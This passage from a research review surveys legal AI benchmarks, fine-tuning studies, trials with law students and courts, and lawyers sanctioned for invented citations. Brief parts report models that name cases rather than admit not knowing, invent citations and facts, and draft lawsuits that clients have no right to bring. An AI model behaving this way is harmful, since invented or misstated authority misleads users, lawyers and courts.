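A reviewing model then threw out duplicates and any answer that the statute did not support, which left 23,905 of 31,777 pairs.

The researchers fine-tuned two small general models with LoRA, a method that trains a few added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the models on the Civil Code and on legal documents from the web, which the models received with the question. GPT-4.1 graded the open answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

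| Model | Civil Code, open | Civil Code, multiple choice | Web documents, open | Web documents, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 60.9 |
| After simple examples | 37.6 | 64.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 |
| After graded examples | 59.2 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.8 | 67.0 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| After simple examples | 46.6 | 67.1 | 41.8 | 66.9 |
| After graded examples | 76.4 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
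| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 72.0 |

Training on the graded examples raised Gemma's Civil Code score by 40 points on open questions but only 8 on multiple choice. The training left out every section that the test used, so Gemma cannot have learned those provisions from it. Much of the 40-point gain probably comes from learning what a correct answer looks like, so the multiple-choice gain is the safer estimate of the improvement a lawyer would notice.

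The simple examples made Llama worse at open questions, by nearly 8 points on the web documents. Bashir and colleagues conclude that careless synthetic data can do harm. But the reviewing model filtered only the graded set, so the study cannot separate the effect of the four levels from the effect of the filtering.

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, Gemma went from 71.6 to 71.0 and Llama from 68.1 to 67.1. Llama also lost 1.7 points on science questions in German, while Gemma gained 1.9. These losses are far smaller than the 14 points the smallest *LegalOne* model lost in mathematics after extra pretraining. LoRA changes a model much less than pretraining does, which may explain the difference.

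### A Korean model for drafting and advice

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALMIDM*, chose their tasks by looking at what 20 legal technology companies in Korea and the United States sell. The tasks were drafting complaints and petitions, summarising judgments, answering questions with and without a document, and answering multiple-choice questions. Their base model was Mi:dm 2.0, an 11.5-billion-parameter Korean and English model from the telecommunications company KT.

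The model was pretrained further on about 770 million tokens of legal text and twice as much general text, then fine-tuned. Lawyers and law graduates wrote some of the fine-tuning examples. GPT-4o wrote others from the statutes, and a program discarded any whose quotation did not appear word for word in the source.

With legal training, Mi:dm's average overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) rose from 23.4 to 37.3, but GPT-4o's rating of its answers rose only from 6.99 to 7.65. The finished model's lead over larger general models was also mostly in wording. Its ROUGE-L was 41.1 against 30.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, but their ratings were 7.87 and 7.80. The model clearly learned the style of Korean complaints and summaries, but the evidence that the content of its answers improved is weaker.

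The multiple-choice test is the better indicator of legal knowledge. The Korean model got 65 per cent right, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the others, got 45 per cent. The test had only 100 questions, but a gap of 20 percentage points is too large to put down to chance.

Jang and colleagues found that mixing general text into both stages of training improved the legal results on average. They also compared ways of using the statute in the examples. The model scored 56 per cent on multiple-choice questions when it learned to write out the provision after its answer, and 65 per cent when it received the provision as part of the question.

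On two general Korean tests, the model scored 70.3 and 44.8 per cent, compared with 70.9 and 55.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Jang and colleagues do not compare these scores with the base model's, so they do not measure how much general ability the model lost through legal training.

### Rules that come from judgments

In a common-law system, courts follow earlier decisions, so the major premise is often something a court said while deciding another case. It has no number or fixed wording, and a lawyer has to separate the rule from the facts of that case and decide how broadly it applies.

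In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) used language models to sort about 2.9 million sentences from the US Supreme Court and Texas criminal courts into facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusions and other text. Rules and analysis can overlap. A sentence that applies a rule to the present case is both, and the paper's guidelines label it a rule. Fine-tuned models sorted the sentences much better than models that only received instructions.

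American lawyers cite a judgment by its place in a printed series. "466 U.S. 668" means page 668 of volume 466 of the Supreme Court's reports, where *Strickland v. Washington* begins. To cite a particular statement in the judgment, they add the page where it appears, called the pinpoint.

### LegalBench

LegalBench is a collection of tasks, mostly on American law. Hazy Research's *Task organization* describes six types, three of which concern rules. In rule-recall tasks, the model must state a rule or what it permits. In rule-application tasks, it must give an explanation with correct inferences, and in rule-conclusion tasks, it must give the outcome under a given rule.

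Claude Fable 5 leads Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of 13 October 2026 with 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. GPT-4o from November 2024 has 82.21, so two years of progress have added about six points. Two thirds of the 151 models score above 79 per cent. These totals combine all six task types, so a model can score high by classifying contract clauses well.

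GLM Legal comes fifteenth with 86.23 per cent. The general models GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash score 84.84 and 83.93, so legal training may have added a point or two if GLM Legal is based on one of them. GLM Legal costs less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Fable 5, which will matter more to many buyers than two points.

One rule-recall question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, but Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 chose Rule 5, which covers serving later papers. Vals AI accepts that the question is tricky. Models similarly confuse neighbouring articles of the Chinese code.

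A harder recall task, and one closer to common-law practice, is Hazy Research's *citation_prediction_open*. The model reads a sentence from a federal appeals court opinion and names the case that best supports it. Only the case the court cited counts as correct, although another might support the sentence equally well. The task has only 55 sentences.

Hu and colleagues tested their models on three LegalBench tasks as well as the Chinese ones. One is a rule-recall task on judicial ethics in New York. Its questions ask whether a judge may do a certain thing, so guessing would get about half of them right. Another, from a dataset called SARA, requires the model to calculate tax.

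| Model | Judicial ethics (higher is better) | SARA error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.836 | 7.05 |
| Grok-4 | 0.805 | 5.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.791 | 9.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.771 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.764 | 7.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.747 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.596 | 8.09 |
| Qwen3-8B after legal training | 0.688 | 1.75 |

On the third task, which concerns proof of causation, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.964 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.946. All scores on that task are multiples of 1/55, so the difference is one question.

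### Calculating a tax bill

SARA gives a model provisions of US tax law and a short story about a taxpayer, and the model has to work out the tax. The original text of section 1 of the tax code, before yearly adjustments, taxes a married couple filing together at 15 per cent on the first 36,900 dollars and 28 per cent on the part from there to 89,150. A couple with a taxable income of 60,000 dollars owes

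0.15 × 36,900 + 0.28 × (60,000 − 36,900) = 12,003 dollars.

A model that applies 28 per cent to the whole income gets 16,800. A model that overlooks the marriage makes an error in the minor premise, so it uses the table for single people and gets the wrong sum, 14,122, even though its arithmetic is correct.

A tax bill, unlike a prison term, has one correct amount, yet models' errors in calculating it vary widely. DeepSeek-R1 has an error of 0.25, while Qwen3-235B, a strong general model, has an error of 9.62, which is higher than that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.1 leads on judicial ethics, but its tax error is 28 times DeepSeek-R1's.

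If the error is an average over the cases, a few absurd amounts could account for most of it, and a model with a high average error might be right in nearly every case. A user would still have to find the few wrong answers. The result at least shows that a model's general rank is not a sound basis for choosing it for tax work.

Hu and colleagues added about 36,000 examples on American law to their Chinese training examples. Legal training cut Qwen3-8B's error by more than three quarters and Llama-3.1-8B's from 21.09 to 4.85. So the training method that worked for Chinese provisions also worked for American law, though on only three tasks.

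### Naming the precedent from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) contains 23,646 questions made from 1,000 recent US judgments and tests 21 models without search. In the retrieval task, the model reads a lawyer's question of 60 to 100 words and has to list the cases the court cited in the judgment the question is based on. In the completion task, it gets two to four of those cases and has to supply the others. Both tasks are scored by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

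| Model | Kind | Retrieval | Completion | Spotting citation errors | Identifying the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 6.80 | 6.35 | 44.87 | 41.64 |
| o4-mini | General | 5.73 | 4.06 | 46.71 | 42.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 3.82 | 4.34 | 41.35 | 36.75 |
| SaulLM-54B | Legal | 3.77 | 4.06 | 75.59 | 39.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 1.81 | 1.67 | 54.95 | 74.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 1.47 | 2.14 | 45.32 | 40.24 |

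No model reaches 7 on either of the first two tasks. Size helps a little, since Llama-3.1-70B scores more than twice as high as the 8B version. The legal model SaulLM-54B ranks in the middle, so its legal pretraining did not solve the problem. It is unknown whether the pretraining helped at all, because Chen and colleagues did not test SaulLM's base model.

The scores exaggerate how bad the models are. One question is about a passenger in New Jersey charged after a warrantless search. The court's list of authorities includes *Nix v. Williams*, a case on evidence that the police would have found anyway, though the question doesn't hint at that issue. An experienced lawyer could give excellent authorities and still match few of the court's. There is no human score for comparison, and a limit of 400 tokens per answer ruled out long lists.

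Even so, the models almost never admitted that they did not know. Chen and colleagues measure this with the misleading answer rate:

rate = low-scoring answers that name a case / all low-scoring answers

where a low score is 40 or less. The rate was above 94 per cent for 20 of the 21 models, and 89 for GPT-5-mini. It is not the share of invented cases, because a real and relevant case counts as misleading if the court did not cite it. Reviewers looked at a sample of the unmatched citations to tell invented cases from real ones, but the audit was qualitative and gives no rate of invention.

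An instruction not to guess lowered the rate from 100 to 63 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90 to 70 per cent for Qwen3-14B, but barely changed it for Mistral-7B. The number of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models check citations better than they produce them, but the scoring makes this doubtful. In the task on citation errors, a model earns 2 points out of 5 for claiming an error where there is none, and 2 for noticing a real error without correcting it. A model that always claims an error and never corrects one therefore scores 40 out of 100, and most models score between 41 and 47. If half the paragraphs are correct, always answering "no error" scores 60. Only SaulLM does better than that, so it is the one clear success for legal training in this test. In the task of identifying a case, naming any wrong case also scores 40,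 and only GPT-5-mini scores far above that.

Han, Burgess and Shareghi (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction*, found the same weakness in Australia. Their test has 55,000 passages and 18,677 different citations. Language models used alone failed almost entirely, whether or not they were trained for law.

### Real cases that do not support the point

A real case that does not support the statement it is cited for is harder to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer can detect by looking it up. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 models on altered citations. The models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to a wrong case. When only the pinpoint page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a citation if the case was on the right topic.

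*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes both kinds of fault in its test, which starts from nearly 28,000 citations in real briefs. One example gives the wrong page and misstates what the court held. Princeton POLARIS Lab's *Legal Hallucination* reports that even the best models invent or misstate precedents often enough to matter.

Search removes part of the difficulty, but finding the right passage is hard for search systems too. In *LePaRD* (2024), the best system succeeded only 59 per cent of the time in finding the passage that a US court had cited, even when it had trained on the 10,000 most cited passages.

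Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, the newest evidence on models that search, tests them on research tasks in many areas of US law. Claude Fable 5 came second with about 40 tool calls per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol made 173 for a similar score. Every model scored 6 to 17 points lower when it had to reconcile authorities from different courts or jurisdictions. A Chinese judge applying the criminal code meets this problem less often, because the legislature has put most of the rules into one text.

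### Which findings travel

Three results recur in several legal systems. General models recall legal sources badly. Xu and colleagues found this for Chinese statutes, and the American and Australian tests show it for judgments. Training a small model on examples that resemble the task improves it in China, Germany, Korea and the United States, though usually more in form than in substance. Models also confuse neighbouring provisions or passages, such as Chinese articles, federal rules or pages of the same judgment.

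Trained classifiers outperformed general models on Chinese, Indian and European human rights cases, but every comparison used a short list of provisions and language models from 2025 or earlier. The classifiers may not outperform the models that now lead LegalBench.

The evidence that models can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons is thinner outside China. The Indian study gives one example and does not measure how often this happens. The findings on prison terms come only from Chinese courts. They depend on wide sentencing ranges, local thresholds and official guidelines, so they do not carry over to a country that sets sentences differently.

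## Use by lawyers and courts

Most tests so far give a model tidy facts and a single question. A real client may tell a confused story, leave out embarrassing facts or ask for the wrong thing. A lawyer or judge who uses a model must also decide how much of its answer to check.

### Clients who leave things out

In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these conditions for Chinese law. Their 39 legal experts prepared 850 questions in 13 practical scenarios, with about 12,500 grading points.

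| Task | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 60 | Ask for the decisive facts that the client has not mentioned |
| Case analysis | 750 | Give a conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes |
| Drafting | 40 | Turn a client's disordered account into a complaint or a defence |

In a consultation, a client may claim to have been "defrauded" even though the elements of fraud are missing. A good answer therefore starts with questions, and the model gets marks for each decisive fact it asks about.

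Shi and colleagues reproduce an answer to a case analysis about a couple who divorced only on paper, to qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental housing, and who later won a lottery. The answer earned 10 out of 10 for its conclusion but 5 out of 20 for statutes, partly because it left out the article on dividing jointly owned property. A language model gave the answer 76.5 out of 80 when marking without the grading points and 49 when marking with them.

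The results cover 24 models, none newer than 2025. The table gives the percentage of available marks for seven of them.

| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Statutes in case analysis | Drafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 48.6 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 53.6 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70.2 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
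| Qwen3-Max | 75.8 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 15.8 | 17.9 | 35.8 |

No model reached 70 overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score for statutes, 53.6, while most models scored above 75 for stating the facts.

GPT-5.2's first place is doubtful. Its published drafting score is 68.6, but it scored 58.3 for complaints and 63.4 for defences, which average 60.8. If those two figures are right, its overall score falls to 67.4 and GPT-5 leads. A few documents can also change the ranking, because the 40 drafting questions count for 30 per cent of the total.

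Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the models tested, also did the marking. Its marks correlated fairly well with those of human experts (0.72 to 0.86, depending on the task). Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but those models did not come first.

Shi and colleagues also examined weak answers from six leading models. All six left out core statutes and key facts, and five cited old or repealed versions of a law. The analysis records only whether a model made each kind of error, not how often.

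When drafting documents, models tended to do what the client asked without checking whether it was possible. DeepSeek and Kimi were particularly likely to draft a lawsuit for someone with no right to sue. Nearly all the models scored lower on complaints than on defences, perhaps because whoever starts a case has to choose the parties, the court and the claims.

### Questions from the public

*Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks at people who use a model without a lawyer. Its example is a tenant who asks whether she can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heater. Advice to send a written notice with a deadline and pay the rent into an escrow account would help her much more than an essay on the landlord's breach.

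Seventeen models were tested with simple prompts and no search. The commercial general models had average scores from 54.7 to 71.8, with DeepSeek-V3 first and Gemini 3 second. Four small general models averaged from 37.6 to 45.7, and four legal models from 2023 and 2024 averaged from 36.3 to 45.0. These averages combine accuracy with similarity to a reference text, so they only roughly separate strong models from weak ones.

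The test also reflects public use less closely than its name suggests. Its questions come from existing datasets, and some involve sorting contract clauses or picking the holding of an American case. The prompts give the model the role of a professional legal assistant or senior lawyer, which a member of the public is unlikely to do.

Prompt wording made a large difference. On Chinese criminal cases, Gemini 3 was right 40.9 per cent of the time when asked directly and 83.8 per cent when asked to reason step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 42.2 to 70.9 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores on the American holdings by one to seven points, and Zheng and colleagues warn that it can make errors worse, though it helped in 11 of their 18 comparisons. Someone who doesn't know to ask for the steps may get a much worse answer from the same model.

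In a dispute over a developer who had blocked access with waste, Gemini 3 based its reasoning on the repealed Property Law, which the Civil Code replaced in 2021. Someone without legal training would have little reason to doubt a law with such an ordinary name. Despite this error, Gemini 3 scored highest of the 17 models for how closely its reasoning resembled that of real courts.

### Legal products, chatbots and lawyers

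Legal research products usually pair a language model with retrieval, which lowers the risk of invented law but does not remove it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading products of this kind hallucinated (gave false or unsupported information) at rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of October 2025 compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with practising lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50 per cent of the score, source quality 40 per cent and presentation 10 per cent.

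All four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69. The legal products averaged 80 per cent on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on sources. Their advantage was therefore better citations, which lawyers need to check the answers.

Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, and that AI won by 31 points on average when it won, while the lawyers won by 9 when they did. These figures cannot all describe the same comparison, because they would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, and the actual lead was 5 to 9 points. The lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the products. Their answers were shorter, and may have lost marks for leaving out points that the law firms expected.

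The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that LexisNexis withdrew its product from every task except legal research in an earlier Vals study. LexisNexis did not take part in the later study on legal research. Companies that expect a poor result have a reason to stay out, so the scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

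That earlier study, from February 2025, found that AI tools did better than lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarising them, but worse at editing contracts and searching company filings.

Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so the products it tested are already old. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, found few studies, each covering particular tools on particular tasks. A buyer in late 2026 has better evidence about the newest general models than about the products built on them.

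### Law students with and without AI

Randomised trials measure whether people work better with a language model, which is what matters to a law firm. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first one in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

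A second trial in 2025 used newer tools. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students from two American law schools each did six assignments. According to Michigan Law (2025), the students worked in random order, doing two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that searches legal sources.

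In Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?*, students did better work with AI on four of the six assignments, and their productivity rose by 34 to 140 per cent. o1-preview improved their legal analysis, while Vincent AI reduced the number of hallucinations. Clarity and organisation improved, but results for accuracy were mixed. Similarly, training on legal text often improved a model's style more than its handling of the law.

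Another trial involving Daniel Schwarcz, which he discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, found that students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later, even without it. This is some evidence against the worry that students who rely on AI will not learn to work without it. But Schwarcz sees risks in using AI to revise a finished analysis.

### Models in court

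Chinese courts already use language models. Dai and Lin report in *JUDICIOUS* that the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced one for trial work in 2024. The Supreme People's Court later launched its own, the Faxin Legal Foundation Model, and courts in Shenzhen, Shanghai and elsewhere use it to help judges with their cases.

China's Supreme People's Court set limits on the courts' use of AI in an opinion of December 2022. AI may assist a judge but may not decide a case, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is only a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

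Dai and Lin tested three general and three legal models on 550 criminal cases. The models were all small and from 2024 or earlier, and none was one of the courts' own. Dai and Lin then added details that should not affect the charge, such as the defendant's wealth, gender or looks, and had the models name the charge again.

The share of correct charges changed by at most four percentage points, except for the legal model Lawyer-LLaMA, whose share fell by 57 points when the defendant was described as pretty. Dai and Lin's bias score counts lighter charges and unusable answers together, so the added text may have confused the model rather than made it lenient towards attractive people. Most of the other models leaned slightly towards harsher charges, but about equally for rich and poor defendants, which suggests general severity more than prejudice. The test left out articles and prison terms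 because most of the models did too badly on them.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a GPT model to repeat a study in which professional judges had decided a case with a legally correct outcome. The judges reached that outcome 52 per cent of the time and the model 100 per cent. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party.

The model behaved like the judge that Beccaria and Montesquieu wanted. But the experiment used only one kind of dispute, and its result gives little evidence about cases in which the law leaves the judge a choice, as in sentencing.

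In the European Union, the AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs and allow people to oversee it. Purely administrative aids, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not in this category, and neither are research tools that only lawyers use. The 2024 Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so a court buying a system should check the current text.

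### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The most detailed trial of a court assistant concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes for each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) checked 188 requests that the court had granted. In 4 per cent, a serious defect should have stopped the judgment, and in another 10 per cent the amount should have been lower.

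They worked with the court to build an assistant for seven requirements. One is that the plaintiff must prove the date of the last payment and must have sued within four years of it. Lawyers had worked out the rules in advance, so the assistant only has to do the work of the minor premise. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It searches the case file, about 55 pages on average, for pages relevant to a requirement.
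2. The model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that matter.
3. A program looks for each of them in the original file and discards any that it cannot find.
4. The model decides whether the file meets the requirement, citing only the passages that remain.

The program in the third step prevents the model from relying on an invented quotation. The model may still misread a real one.

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave half the work to students with the assistant and half to students without it. Each student had up to ten minutes per case. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on four of the requirements.

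| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance of the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

Across all seven requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster. Judging by the published savings, a full review took roughly 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. Even students with the assistant needed slightly more time than the court's attorneys have, although the attorneys are more experienced.

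The assistant helped most when readers had to find one fact in many pages. When a plaintiff asked for more than the complaint allowed, students noticed 94 per cent of the time with the assistant and 61 per cent without it. There were only 18 such cases, and 11 with a defect serious enough to stop the judgment, so the results for rare defects are uncertain.

Giving the defendants names that suggested a different race or gender changed the assistant's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Questions about dates and amounts probably leave less room for bias than questions about character.

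### Whether people notice mistakes

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's wrong answer to a question the person would have got right alone. Worledge and colleagues found some of it on most requirements. The students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the correct advice they accepted outweighed the wrong advice. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, so they were not just copying it.

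*Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of risk-assessment tools, which score a defendant's likely future conduct. It found that the tools had at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions, and it found no sign that judges treat them as a shortcut. One study found that their influence declined over time.

A risk score is easy to ignore, though, because it comes without an argument. Language models give reasons, and the ratings of SyLeR showed that reasons can raise trust more than they raise correctness. Students using the Los Angeles assistant had quotations they could look up and ten minutes to do so. A judge with a heavy caseload and an uncited draft has less time and no citations to check.

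### Invented authorities

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings are the clearest examples of over-reliance on language models. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects court decisions that deal with such filings and had identified 2,334 of these decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The number includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where there was a sum to pay, the median was 3,000 dollars and the largest was about 110,000. Some of the lawyers had used products made for their profession, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel.

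Courts punish lawyers more severely for hiding an error than for making it. An American appeals court fined a lawyer 2,500 dollars in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the invented cases from a brief but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, so the brief kept its major premises without any authority for them. The judge called this a cover-up.

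The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin has logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, and he mainly credits better models. Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now has about 940 cases from before 2026, so he must have added more than 200 of those later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow as well.

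Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*) gave eight versions of free ChatGPT about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, significantly more than an earlier model. People without a lawyer are the most likely to depend on free versions.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October. Some involve experienced lawyers. A senior English prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

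Models can distort the facts as well as the law, as in two cases where searching a legal database would not have revealed the problem. A New Mexico court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an English police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could, to obtain the highest sentence.

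### What a check can catch

Software can now do much of the routine checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson put errors into 1,300 excerpts from American briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web to look for them.

| Error | What the checker needs | Errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A list of cases | 100 |
| The reference leads to a different case | A list of cases | 97.1 |
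| The case does not support the point | The judgment, read with care | 84.0 |
| The quotation is not exact | The text of the judgment | 82.6 |
| The page is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2 |

The figure for wrong pages is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The percentages cover only the errors that GPT-5 found, not the correct citations that it may have rejected.

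Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds two mistakes that are harder to find. A brief may cite a real case that a higher court has overturned, and detecting this takes a service that tracks later decisions. A brief may also concede a point or drop a strong argument, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models made both mistakes.

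In a country with a legal code, a reader can quickly look up a cited article and use a dated collection of statutes to check whether it has been repealed. The reader can notice a missing article, such as Article 24 in Zhu's case, only by going back to the facts. A checklist makes this much easier, as the seven requirements did in Los Angeles, but someone has to write one for each kind of case.

A wrong sentence is even harder to detect. A program that checks the term against the legal range would accept one to two years in the Hunan fraud case unless it also had the province's threshold. If the term is within the correct range but too long, checking it against the rules won't reveal the mistake. The reader would have to compare sentences in similar cases, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.
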